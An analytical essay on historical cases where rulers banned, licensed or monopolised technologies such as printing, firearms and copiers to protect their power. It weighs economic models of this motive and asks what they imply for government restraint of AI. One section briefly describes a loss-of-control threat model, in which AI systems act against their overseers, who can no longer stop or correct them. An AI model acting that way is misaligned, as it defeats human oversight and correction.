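# When rulers suppressed technologies to keep power, and what that implies for restraint on AI

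## Suppressing a technology to keep power: definitions and cases

Rulers have sometimes banned, licensed or monopolised a technology because they thought other people would use it against them. The most often cited examples are printing in the Ottoman Empire, firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868) and copying machines in the Soviet Union. In the usual account, the government gave up something useful, such as cheap books or better weapons, and kept power in exchange.

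Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous want governments to limit it, but doubt that governments will do so out of concern for humanity. Rulers' concern for their own power may be a more reliable motive. If it was enough to keep printing presses and guns out of use, it might also be enough to stop today's governments from building, or letting others build, an AI that could displace them.

Writers on AI governance cite nuclear weapons as a precedent more often than the suppression of presses and copiers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, finds that these writers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Governments feared one another in the nuclear case, but they suppressed presses and copiers because they feared their own subjects. It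 is not obvious that this second kind of fear can lead to restraint between states.

### One motive among several

The regime-control motive is a ruler's wish to restrict a technology because it could weaken his hold on power. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) build a theory on this motive in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. An innovation can raise output, and so the income a ruler can tax, but also make him more likely to be replaced. They call this the political replacement effect. One of their examples is the railway in nineteenth-century Austria-Hungary, where the state came to see trains as "carriers of the dreaded revolution", a phrase they take from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron.

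Similar rules can have other motives, such as protecting a trade's income, as when scribes ask for a law against presses. Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish this from the political motive. They argue that a group that expects to keep its power after the change can use that power to take a share of the gains, so the economic loss alone gives it little reason to object. British landowners kept their political power and supported industrialisation, even though it hurt land values. The argument fits people who hold political power better than it fits a guild, which cannot tax the new trade and has to petition someone who can. A ban that follows a guild's petition may therefore have two motives, the guild's and the ruler's.

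Religious objections are harder to separate from political ones. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) quotes an early European traveller who wrote that the Turks would not print their scriptures because printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures, and would not put up public clocks because clocks would weaken the authority of the muezzins, who call the faithful to prayer. The first reason is doctrinal, but the second concerns the standing of a religious institution. A ruler may depend on that institution for his legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of his right to rule, which makes them easier to tax and govern. If he does, whatever harms the clergy also harms him, and we cannot tell from a decree that cites only religion whether doctrine or politics mattered more.

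Governments also restrict technologies for public safety. A government that licenses gunpowder mills may simply be afraid of explosions. In principle, this motive differs from keeping power in who is in danger, the public or the ruler, but some dangers threaten both.

Finally, a technology may be missing because nobody wanted it or nobody thought of it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas gives the example of the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. It appeared only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, although no ruler had held it back. The mere absence of presses or guns is therefore weak evidence that anyone suppressed them.

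### Forms of suppression

A ban, in the strict sense, forbids a technology to everyone in a territory, including the state. Such bans are rare and tend to be short-lived. In January 1535 Francis I of France prohibited the printing of books on pain of death, a few months after Protestants had put up placards against the Mass, including one on his bedroom door. He soon withdrew the edict.

Most so-called bans are selective restrictions, which allow some users or uses and forbid others. The French crown, for example, came to restrict printing through licences. According to Rideau's *Commentary on the French Censorship Act of 1547*, the crown at first encouraged printing, largely for economic reasons. As conflict between Catholics and Protestants worsened, Henri II issued edicts in 1547 and 1551 that established pre-publication censorship and a system of permissions. In 1563 his son Charles IX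 made printing without permission punishable by hanging or strangling, according to History of Information's *Charles IX Forbids Any French Printer from Printing Without Permission*. Printing continued in France throughout, under printers the crown could choose and watch.

Registration lets owners keep their machines while telling the authorities where the machines are. A Polish regulation of August 1984, published in the official gazette, Dziennik Ustaw (1984), required duplicators, photocopiers and workshops that made rubber stamps to be re-registered by the end of that year. Printing establishments had to keep their order books for ten years. The ministers of defence and of the interior wrote separate rules for their own units.

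Under a state monopoly, the government keeps the technology for itself. France did this with the optical telegraph, a chain of towers that passed signals by movable arms. A law of 1837, which the Musée de La Poste quotes, punished anyone who sent signals from place to place without authorisation, whether by telegraph or "by any other means", with a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs. The law was a response to a fraud. Between 1834 and 1836, bankers had bribed operators on the Paris–Bordeaux line to insert messages that helped them speculate on the stock exchange. The wording was broad enough to cover rebels too, but the museum's account does not give them as the reason for the law.

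A government can also control the supplies a technology needs instead of restricting the technology itself. The modern example is the specialised chips that companies need to train and run large AI models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that most of these chips are in American data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing fast. AI companies and smaller groups also keep publishing methods for training a model on machines in many different places. Both trends make control through chips harder the longer a government waits.

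### Three tests, and the three famous cases

Three tests help separate actual suppression from an appealing story about it: whether there is a rule from the time, whether a source from the time states the motive, and whether the rule changed what people had or did.

The English sawmill shows why the test of the rule matters. According to Maas in Verfassungsblog, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Historians can also come to believe in a ban that never existed.

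In most cases, motive is the hardest test to meet. Gerschenkron's line about railways and revolution, for example, is a historian's judgement from 1970 on the Habsburg government. A minister's letter saying the same thing would be stronger evidence. Governments seldom write down that they are afraid of their own people and are more likely to cite order, faith or morals. Evidence of motive therefore often has to come from private papers or from hostile witnesses, who have their own reasons to accuse the government.

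For Romania's 1983 restrictions on typewriters, there is good evidence of the rule and the motive, but not of the effect. The *Situation Report* (1983) of 18 April from Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, the American-funded broadcaster to the Communist bloc, covered new restrictions on typewriters and copying machines. The decree took effect on 28 April. According to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, it required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police, and its stated purpose was to stop troublemakers from typing anti-Communist leaflets. It may not have reduced the number of leaflets in circulation, since people could hide or borrow typewriters. Even a rule that everybody evades is good evidence of what the ruler feared, but it doesn't show that restraint works, which is what matters for AI.

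Historians dispute the popular version of at least two of the three famous cases.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support the claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing, and that the claim began with early modern European scholars who wanted to explain why Ottomans did not print (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). Policy writers still repeat that Sultan Selim I made printing punishable by death in 1515; Juma (2016), for instance, writes that he "is said to have decreed" it.

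Historians who have studied gun registers and village records find that farmers in Tokugawa Japan went on keeping guns with official permission. In the popular account, the shoguns pacified Japan and then gave up guns for two and a half centuries so that commoners could not threaten the samurai. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists this "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" as fact.

Soviet institutions kept photocopiers behind locked doors and logged their use to stop people from copying samizdat, the uncensored texts that circulated privately. Few doubt that these controls existed, but it is unclear how much they hindered people who had typewriters and carbon paper.

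### Two ways to lose control

"Losing control" means two different things in discussions of AI, and the historical cases speak to only one of them.

A ruler can lose power to other people who have a technology, such as rebels, a rival faction or a foreign state. A press or a gun can threaten him only through the people who have it. States can fear each other for the same reason. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what happens if America's adversaries come to believe that the United States could use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Even if such AI proves technically impossible, that belief may raise the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could lower the risk by demonstrating that it would not use AI in that way.

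A ruler can also lose control to the AI itself, which means that AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer stop or correct them. *The Closing Window* describes one way this could happen. Companies are racing to automate AI research, which may lead directly to catastrophically dangerous models and may also take away governments' ability to restrict the research. Nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to cause this, so people may discover the threshold only after crossing it.

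The two fears call for different rules. A ruler who fears other people having AI can keep it for himself and deny it to them, for which a licence, a register or a monopoly is enough. A ruler who fears the AI itself has to stop his own laboratories too, which is closer to a ban in the strict sense. If foreign laboratories continue, he also needs international restraint, an arrangement by which several states limit what they themselves build or use.

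### Maas's survey of technological restraint

Maas has assembled a much larger sample than the three famous cases. In an essay in Verfassungsblog, he defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. The list behind the essay has, by his own account, about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much further analysis. He subjectively grades each case on how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to AI, and he distinguishes restraint that an actor chose alone from restraint that several actors coordinated or outsiders imposed. The list is still incomplete, according to the notes to *Can we pause AI Development?*, a podcast interview with him from June 2023.

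Maas sorts his delayed technologies by cause:

| Cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle |
| Doubt about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England |
| Local taste | Electric cars, which held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s |
| Government policy | Tokugawa firearms |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme |
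| Earlier choices that drew money elsewhere | Neural networks, after attention and funding had gone to a rival approach to AI |

He also includes technologies that people proposed or began and then dropped. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early design for something like an internet. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

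The regime-control motive hardly appears in any of this. Government policy is the only listed cause of delay that could include it, and the example given is the disputed Japanese one. OGAS might also qualify, if the committee's reasons turned out to be about keeping power. The survey does support the more general claim that states leave promising technologies alone more often than people assume. Maas thinks his list is probably an undercount. People remember new weapons and failed treaties more readily than machines that were never built, and those who do come across an unbuilt machine tend to assume it could never have worked.

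Sometimes the technology could never have worked, or not at a bearable price. Maas acknowledges that in some of his cases the people in charge stopped because they thought the technology was unviable, too expensive or redundant. The same may be true of other cases that he explains differently. He attributes the decline of the electric car to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries explain a good deal of it without any appeal to taste. Even lithium-ion cells, a far later invention, stored only about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in the early 1990s, against around 300 some three decades later, and a motorist of the 1900s had nothing close to either.

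Many of the cases are also limited to one or two countries. The delay in India's bomb, for example, did not delay any other country's. The list also does not count the dangerous technologies that states pursued anyway, so it cannot be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

Maas is cautious about applying the record to AI. In past cases, a single country could hold back more easily when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution owned the project, or when the public disliked the idea. He finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI. A state that cancels an atomic aeroplane because it is expensive and dangerous gives up little that it wanted, so its decision is a poor guide to how it would treat a technology that already earns money and that its rivals are building.

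## Theory: when a ruler gains by blocking a technology

A ruler who lives on taxes has reason to welcome anything that makes his subjects richer. If a technology raises output by a fifth, the same tax rate brings in a fifth more revenue. In principle, he could accept even a technology that will cost him his throne, because the people who gain from it could pay him to stand aside and still come out ahead. This argument applies the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will make any change that increases the total they have to share.

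Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a bargain to pay the ruler for allowing a new technology fails because nobody can credibly promise to keep it. The payment would fall due after he had lost power, when he would have no tax collectors or soldiers to enforce the debt and his successors would have no reason to honour it. Paying him in advance would not help much, since a new government can confiscate a former ruler's fortune. Land is particularly easy to seize, which is one reason they suggest for the Russian tsar's hostility to industry. The ruler therefore counts only the gains he expects to stay in power long enough to tax, and he may block a change that would benefit the country as a whole.

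The term "political replacement effect" adapts an older idea about companies. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because the new product would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. A ruler who innovates likewise risks losing an advantage he already has.

### Income against survival

The model has one ruler, a population of citizens and an endless supply of possible replacements for the ruler. In each period the ruler first decides whether to adopt a new technology, which costs nothing to introduce. Chance then determines how costly it would be to remove him. The citizens see this cost and either keep him or replace him. A replacement makes his own decision about the technology, and whoever is in power at the end of the period collects the tax. A ruler who is replaced gets nothing from then on.

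The ruler's choice depends on three numbers. The first, α, is the factor by which the technology multiplies output, so α = 1.2 means a 20 per cent increase. The second, μ, measures the ruler's security. It is the average cost to the citizens of replacing a ruler who has adopted the technology, as a share of output. At μ = 0 they would be better off replacing him half the time, and at μ = 1/2 or above they never would be. The third, γ, measures how much innovation erodes his security. If he blocks the technology, the average cost of replacing him is γμ instead of μ. At γ = 1 innovation does not affect his security, while at γ = 4 the average cost of replacing him is four times as high if he blocks the technology as if he adopts it.

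In any given period, the actual cost of replacing the ruler is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of its average. Citizens remove a ruler who has adopted the technology only if this cost is negative, so he survives with probability 1/2 + μ. If he has blocked it, replacing him also brings citizens the output gain, α − 1, because any newcomer will adopt the technology at once. The newcomer has no reason to block it, since the citizens have already made their choice for that period and cannot punish him for adopting. They therefore keep a ruler who blocks only if replacing him would cost more than α − 1, which happens with probability 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1).

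The ruler adopts if

α · P[1/2 + μ] ≥ P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)]

where P turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, because both expressions are probabilities. On the left is his chance of surviving adoption, multiplied by the larger income he would then enjoy. On the right is his chance of surviving if he blocks, with income at its old level.

With α = 1.2 and γ = 4, the results are as follows:

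| Security, μ | Chance of survival if he adopts | The same, times 1.2 | Chance of survival if he blocks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopts |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | Adopts |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.00 | Adopts |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The ruler blocks only if μ lies between about 0.11 and 0.33. At μ = 0, he has no advantage to protect, and blocking would only give the citizens another reason to get rid of him. At μ = 0.40, he would be perfectly safe if he blocked, but he adopts because a fifth more income is worth a one-in-ten risk of losing power. Secure rulers who adopt in this model may therefore still be taking a risk. Adoption is completely safe only if μ is at least 0.50.

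A smaller gain makes blocking more attractive. With α = 1.05 and the same γ, the range in which the ruler blocks widens to between about 0.03 and 0.45. With larger gains the range shrinks, and it disappears once the technology raises output by more than about 39 per cent. If the technology at least doubles output, no value of γ will make a ruler block it, because a ruler who adopts always has at least a 50 per cent chance of keeping power, and a doubled income makes up for even the highest possible risk of losing it. This is a serious limitation in applying the model to advanced AI, which might bring very large gains and also make it nearly certain that the ruler loses power, a combination the model cannot represent.

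### Why innovation would weaken a ruler

If γ were not above 1, no ruler in the model would block a technology, because citizens are happier with a ruler who makes them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons for assuming that γ is above 1. One is that the gains often go to the ruler's competitors, as when industrialisation enriched the nineteenth-century bourgeoisie, who then used their money to seek political power.

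Another justification concerns soldiers. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 of them and ten provinces, and he knows from experience that only two of the provinces are dangerous. He puts 5,000 men in each. A new technology creates new winners and losers, and he no longer knows where trouble will start, so he has to spread his army over all ten provinces at 1,000 men each. If 5,000 soldiers keep the chance of a successful revolt in a dangerous province down to 5 per cent, and 1,000 soldiers only to 25 per cent, his overall chance of being overthrown rises from about 10 per cent to about 44 per cent. (The figures are invented, but the formula is theirs.)

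The remaining justification is that a ruler has survived challenges under present conditions, which suggests he is unusually well suited to them. If conditions change, he is more likely to be an average ruler facing new challengers.

These are all side effects of economic change. Rulers who restricted presses, guns and copiers had a more direct fear, that people would use the machines themselves against the government. A high γ can represent that too, since it measures only how much security the ruler loses by adopting a technology, whatever the cause.

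The finding that very insecure rulers adopt depends on the assumption that innovation removes a proportion of the ruler's advantage, so that a ruler with no advantage has nothing to lose. Suppose instead that adoption took 0.3 off every ruler's chance of survival. With α = 1.2, a ruler with μ = 0 would survive with probability 0.2 if he adopted and 0.3 if he blocked. He would block, because 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is less than 0.3.

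The historical evidence that political competition keeps leaders innovative is also thin. The main example in the 2002 version is the nineteenth-century United States. Britain and Germany are the examples of secure elites, and Russia and Austria-Hungary fall in between. The introduction to Acemoglu and Robinson's revised 2006 version no longer uses the American example in this way.

### What else the ruler stands to lose

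In the basic model, a country's level of development does not affect whether its ruler gains by blocking technology. If one ruler gains by blocking, so will every later one, and technology advances only when citizens overthrow a ruler and his replacement adopts the innovation. The level of development does matter when Acemoglu and Robinson give the ruler a second income that does not grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. He then has more to lose if he is overthrown.

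The ruler with μ = 0.10 adopted narrowly, by 0.72 to 0.70. If he also has rents, and values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, their formula implies that he will block until his tax income is about 3.8 times his rents. Blocking can therefore end as a country develops, because each overthrow brings in a newcomer who adopts one more technology, and tax income eventually exceeds rents by enough that established rulers stop resisting.

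Education also helps, because skilled workers add more to the output of factories than to the rent of land. But a ruler who would block factories to keep power may also decline to educate his subjects, since educated people can more easily organise against him.

### A rival abroad

Acemoglu and Robinson then add a single period in which a foreign state may also invade and depose the ruler. The invader is more likely to succeed if it is technologically ahead. The danger depends on φ, the severity of the threat, and δ, how advanced the rival is, which matter only through their product. The ruler escapes invasion with probability P[α/φδ] if he adopts the technology and P[1/φδ] if he blocks it. He must survive both his subjects and the invader to keep power, so we multiply the left side of the earlier condition by the first probability and the right side by the second.

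The ruler with μ = 0.25 blocked when he had no foreign enemy, because adopting was worth 0.90 to him and blocking 1.00. When he faces one and φδ = 2, adopting gives him a 60 per cent chance of escaping invasion and blocking gives him 50 per cent. Adopting is then worth 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54 and blocking 1.00 × 0.5 = 0.50, so he adopts.

With α = 1.2 and γ = 4, a threat of this size shrinks the range in which rulers block from 0.11–0.33 to about 0.16–0.19, so most of the rulers who would have blocked no longer do. No threat closes the range completely, because adoption can improve the ruler's odds of escaping invasion by a fifth at most. Even so, fear of losing power is less likely to restrain a technology when rival states are also developing it.

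A foreign threat can make a ruler want to innovate without making it safe for him to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the Ottoman sultan Selim III began the New Order, a set of military, fiscal and economic reforms, in 1792 and 1793, partly because he needed a stronger army against Russia. The model predicts this response to a foreign threat. But the groups that stood to lose from the reforms, among them the janissaries (the sultan's standing infantry), joined forces and deposed him in 1807, with a legal opinion from the chief religious authority.

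The foreign rival in the model is also very simple. The threat comes as a surprise, lasts for one period and never returns, and the rival does not react to the ruler's decisions. A follow-up paper by Garner and Chaudhry, cited in a footnote by Acemoglu and Robinson, models competition between countries in more detail. In their model, a reform that leads to innovation in one country can push a threatened neighbour to improve as well.

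### Restrictions short of a ban

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler can only adopt a technology or block it, although most real suppression has been selective. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) give their ruler a range of choices in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*. They wanted to explain why the Ottomans took up gunpowder quickly but, on their reading of a disputed record, severely restricted printing in Arabic characters until the 1720s.

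In Coşgel and colleagues' model, the ruler cares about revenue. He taxes the surplus that citizens produce, S₀, but loses part of the tax to evasion, corruption and the cost of collection. If the nominal rate is 20 per cent and half the tax is lost, his effective rate, β₀, is 10 per cent. Legitimacy raises the effective rate because people pay more readily. Coşgel and colleagues use the word more broadly than most writers and count both force and loyalty as sources of legitimacy, so both soldiers and clergy can supply it.

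They then line up the possible uses of a new technology from the least to the most productive and call the position on this line θ. At θ = 1 nobody uses the technology, and the surplus is S₀. At a higher θ the surplus is S₀θ. The technology also changes the effective tax rate, which becomes β₀e^(γθ). This γ has nothing to do with the one in the previous model. It measures the effect on legitimacy, and is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. The ruler's revenue is the tax rate times the surplus:

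β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

If γ is negative, a higher θ gives the ruler a smaller share of a larger surplus. His revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ, and his best policy depends on where that peak falls. The table gives his revenue, in units of β₀S₀, when the most productive use is at θ = 3. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Effect on legitimacy, γ | Revenue at θ = 1 (ban) | Revenue at θ = 2 | Revenue at θ = 3 (free use) | Best policy |
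|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 1.34 | 1.65 | Free adoption |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.67 | Cap at θ = 2 |
| −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Ban |

With γ = −0.5, each one-unit increase in θ cuts the ruler's tax rate by about 39 per cent. Going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 doubles the surplus, so his revenue rises despite the lower rate. Going from 2 to 3 increases the surplus by only half, so his revenue falls. He therefore permits uses up to θ = 2 and forbids the rest.

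The country loses far more from the cap than the ruler gains. If β₀ is 10 per cent, holding the technology at θ = 2 instead of 3 brings him less than one per cent of S₀ in extra revenue, while the country loses surplus equal to S₀. In principle, the citizens could offer to compensate him in return for free use. But he wants the cap because free use would make them less willing to pay him, so he has little reason to trust the offer. The commitment problem therefore arises here too, even though he never loses his throne.

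### The cost of enforcement

Bans and caps also need inspectors, and sometimes bribes, so Coşgel and colleagues subtract an enforcement cost, C(θ), from revenue. In the middle row of the table, the cap is worth about 0.07 more to the ruler than free use, so he will drop it if enforcing it costs more than that. In the bottom row, the ban is worth about 0.22 more than free use, so he will pay up to that much to enforce it. Enforcement costs usually make restriction less likely. The exception they mention is a technology that itself makes suppression cheaper, as some military inventions do.

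They suggest that it was easier to forbid a typeface than particular titles, and that this is why the Ottoman rule, as they reconstruct it, applied to Arabic characters while Jewish and Armenian printers could use their own scripts. Suppression was harder in Europe, where a printer harassed by one ruler could move to another's territory. Rivalry between states therefore undermines suppression in two ways. It makes a ruler fear invasion if he falls behind, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and it makes his rules harder to enforce, as in this account.

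The contrast between guns and presses fits the model well. Gunpowder helped the sultans conquer territory and strengthened the soldiers who collected their taxes, so it raised both the surplus and the ruler's share of it. Printing threatened the religious scholars, who told people that the sultan had a right to rule and whose authority rested on teaching by word of mouth. According to Coşgel and colleagues, these scholars had lost much of their standing by the eighteenth century, and provincial notables had become another source of support. Printing therefore threatened less of the sultan's support, and he permitted it. The argument is plausible, but Coşgel and colleagues do not measure legitimacy in either period. They also concede that they have no direct data on whether literacy and urbanisation increased the demand for books over the same centuries, which would explain the change more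 simply.

Placing uses on a line from less to more productive is also an awkward way to describe real restrictions, because it implies that a ruler always forbids the most productive uses. A seditious pamphlet is not more productive than a Bible or a textbook. The French crown controlled printing by choosing who could print and by reviewing texts before publication, not by capping how productive printing could be. The model explains why a ruler might settle for partial restriction, but it does little to explain which uses he would restrict.

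### Keeping the technology for oneself

In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu separates "political losers", who fear for their power, from "economic losers", who would keep their power but lose income. The 2002 paper put little weight on lost income, on the grounds that people with power can always take a share of the gains. The lecture describes cases where they can't. For example, if an elite can extract money only through monopolies and a new technology breaks them, it has no good way to tax the people who benefit. It may then block the technology even if its power is perfectly safe. This makes it harder to infer the regime-control motive from blocking alone.

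His model of the political losers is simpler than the earlier one. If the elite resist the technology, their payoff stays the same for ever. If they allow it, their payoff rises, but they may lose power in the following period and be worse off from then on. Suppose they now receive 100 a year, would receive 120 with the technology, and would receive 40 after losing power, which happens with probability 0.3. An elite that values next year's income at 80 per cent of this year's will allow the technology, but one that values it at 90 per cent will block it. In general, the more the elite care about the future, the more they resist, because the gain starts at once and the loss comes later.

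The surprising result that patient rulers are more likely to block a technology does not hold in every version of the theory. In the basic 2002 model, the ruler's patience does not affect his decision. In the version with rents, patience makes him slightly more willing to adopt the technology, because a patient ruler gives more weight to the series of improvements that would follow. The first result is therefore not enough on its own to support conclusions about long-lived dynasties or parties.

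Acemoglu raises another possibility that is more useful for the history of restrictions. The elite can try to monopolise the new technology, or allow it together with more surveillance and repression. They then gain less than they would from free adoption but are also less likely to lose power. In the example above, suppose that monopolising the technology brings them 110 a year instead of 120 and cuts the risk of losing power from 0.3 to 0.1. For the elite that values next year at 90 per cent, free adoption is worth about 984, blocking 1,000 and monopoly 1,037. That elite would therefore monopolise the technology, whereas it would have blocked it if the only alternative were free adoption.

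Strict bans may be rare because a ruler can restrict a technology partially instead. Acemoglu and Robinson's original model predicts either blocking or adoption. Coşgel and colleagues show that a ruler may prefer a partial restriction because it brings in more revenue, and the lecture shows that he may also prefer it because it is safer. He blocks a technology completely only if he cannot feasibly control who uses it.

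Some technologies also help rulers stay in power. Acemoglu cites research on the Chinese government's use of AI-based surveillance to control dissent. In terms of the Ottoman model, a surveillance system resembles gunpowder more than the printing press because it strengthens the people who keep the ruler in place. A ruler who wants to keep power therefore has a reason to adopt it. Acemoglu adds that there is "very little work" on the political economy of technology choices, so these models have had few direct tests.

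### What the models leave open

The theory is hard to test because nobody has measured its main quantities. Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the Ottoman and Chinese elites resisted change if they were as entrenched as people suppose, since the theory predicts that very secure rulers will adopt new technology. They answer that γ may have been very high, or that these elites were less secure than they looked, given how many sultans their opponents deposed or beheaded. Either answer may be right, but a historian who chooses μ and γ after seeing the outcome can make the model fit almost any case. Russia's change of course after the Crimean War presents a similar problem. Defeat could have made the tsar less secure at home, more afraid of foreign armies, or both, and each would explain why he began to industrialise. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude by calling for quantitative measures of political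 competition and of elites' attitudes to technology.

Even good measures would not show how a particular ruler reasoned. In the models, a self-interested ruler can gain by blocking, which makes the regime-control motive believable, but a pious or badly informed ruler might issue the same decree. Officials sometimes come close to stating the motive themselves. Acemoglu quotes Friedrich von Gentz, an influential figure in the Habsburg government, who did not want the masses to become well-off and independent: "How could we otherwise rule over them?" But Gentz was speaking of prosperity in general, not a decision about any one machine. A country can also lack a technology its rulers would welcome. Acemoglu points out that despotic governments discourage the experimentation that innovation needs, and from outside this can look the same as blocking.

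Both original models also assume that the technology is good for the country. A planner who cared only about total output would always adopt it, so every restriction is a loss the ruler imposes on everyone else. People who want to restrain AI believe it could do enormous harm to rulers and subjects alike. Adding such a harm to the models would give a ruler a safety motive for holding back, separate from the fear of being replaced.

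Finally, only one ruler makes choices in each model. He can forbid a technology at home, but he can't make an agreement with a rival or check whether the rival is keeping it. The ruler with μ = 0.25 blocks when he is safe from invasion and adopts when φδ = 2, so if he and his rival could remove the threat between them, he would go back to blocking. Neither model includes a game between states, so they can't be used to work out whether two frightened rulers could reach and keep such an agreement.

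## Decrees and travellers' reports: printing in the Ottoman Empire

In the familiar account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in 1485, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Muslims in the empire then printed nothing until 1727, when İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Transylvania, got permission to open a press in Istanbul. Europeans had begun printing with movable type nearly three hundred years earlier, in the 1440s.

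### The missing decrees

The account depends on two decrees that nobody has produced. In a 2017 study, Kathryn Schwartz compared the surviving documents on the sultans' attitude to printing with what historians had written about it, and traced the story of the ban back from author to author. Pearse, who quotes her article at length, reports that she found no copy of either decree. The earliest published claim she could find was by André Thevet, a French priest and cosmographer, in 1584, about a century after Bayezid's supposed order.

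Thevet made the claim in a chapter on Gutenberg and gave no source. He dated the order to 1483, not 1485, and wrote that it forbade the Turks to use printed books, rather than to print them. In the same passage he said he was certain that Armenians wrote their books only by hand, although an Armenian press had worked in Istanbul from 1567 to 1569. Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* points out that Bayezid received a printed Italian geography as a gift from Florence in 1483, the year he supposedly outlawed such books. Leber also notes that Thevet had lived in Constantinople around 1549 and must have learned there that Jews were printing.

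Later Europeans repeated him. By 1848 a popular Edinburgh magazine was reporting that Muslims had obeyed the two decrees "with equal ignorance and fanaticism". Ottoman writers took up the story in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth, according to the abstract of Schwartz's article. An Ottoman author who mentions the ban may therefore be repeating a European book rather than giving independent evidence.

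Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli was among the early Europeans who denied that any prohibition kept the Turks from printing. He had dealt with the Ottomans for twenty years, fought against them, lived among them as a prisoner and collected more than six hundred oriental manuscripts. In a book published in 1732, he wrote that the Turks did not print because they did not want to take away the living of the copyists, whom he numbered at 90,000 in Constantinople. He added that they had told this to Christians and Jews who hoped to make money by bringing in presses.

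Pearse accepts most of Schwartz's findings but not her conclusion. He asks how many orders of any kind survive from Bayezid's time, and notes that a sultan's order lapsed when his reign ended. He thinks there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", whether or not there was ever a decree. He is right that the lack of a surviving decree proves little by itself, but the lack of presses doesn't prove much either, since perhaps hardly anyone wanted to print. Marsigli's story is evidence that some Christians and Jews did want to and were turned away, though Marsigli stresses that the refusal was not based on any law.

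### Who printed before 1727

Many people printed in the empire under the sultans who had supposedly forbidden it. David and Samuel ibn Nahmias, brothers who had left Spain, brought their equipment from Naples and finished the first book printed in Istanbul, a code of Jewish law, on 13 December 1493. In the closing note, the editor dated the book by the reign of "the great Mohammedan King Sultan Bayezid" and asked God to help the sultan. An editor would be unlikely to print this under a ruler who executed people for printing. Leber counts more than 460 titles from Jewish presses in the empire during the sixteenth century, 280 of them from Constantinople.

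Armenians and Greeks followed, with more trouble. Sabev (2025) recounts in *The Müteferrika Press* that the monk Nicodemus Metaxas set up a Greek press in Istanbul in 1627 and printed three books. Jesuit missionaries, backed by the French embassy, persuaded the court that he was printing against Islam, and in January 1628 the janissaries destroyed the press. The Jesuits' real objection was to a treatise against them. In 1701 the authorities closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic propaganda among Armenians who belonged to their own officially recognised church. Two documents from that case survive. After an inspection, officials shut only the presses that printed "Frankish" doctrine and left the others alone, reasoning that Armenians had been printing since ancient times.

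Those documents are good evidence that the state did not object to the printing press itself, but intervened when a book upset one of the religious communities through which it governed. Sabev knows of no permit for a non-Muslim press from before the nineteenth century, either in the archives or reproduced in a book, and thinks such presses probably needed none. But the Armenian printer of 1567 wrote in a preface that he had to deal with his own church, the Greek patriarch and the Ottoman authorities, so at least some printers had to negotiate.

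A narrower rule is more plausible than a general ban. Several travellers reported that Jews could print in any language except Turkish and Arabic. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, wrote that they were "prohibited from doing so", and the Czech traveller Kryštof Harant wrote much the same half a century later. Leber doubts both accounts. Belon also claimed that the Jews printed in Latin, Greek and German, for which there is no evidence at that date, and Harant may have copied from Belon. Jacob Roman ibn Pekuda, a Jewish book collector who wanted to revive Hebrew printing in Istanbul, is a better witness, because he was planning a book himself and had no reason to invent a restriction. In a letter of 1634, which Sabev cites, he explained that he would have to print the Arabic part of the book in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want printing in Arabic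 type.

This rule, if it was one, did not hold everywhere. Athanasios Dabbās, the Christian metropolitan of Aleppo, ran a press for Arabic books there from 1706 to 1711, well before Müteferrika opened his.

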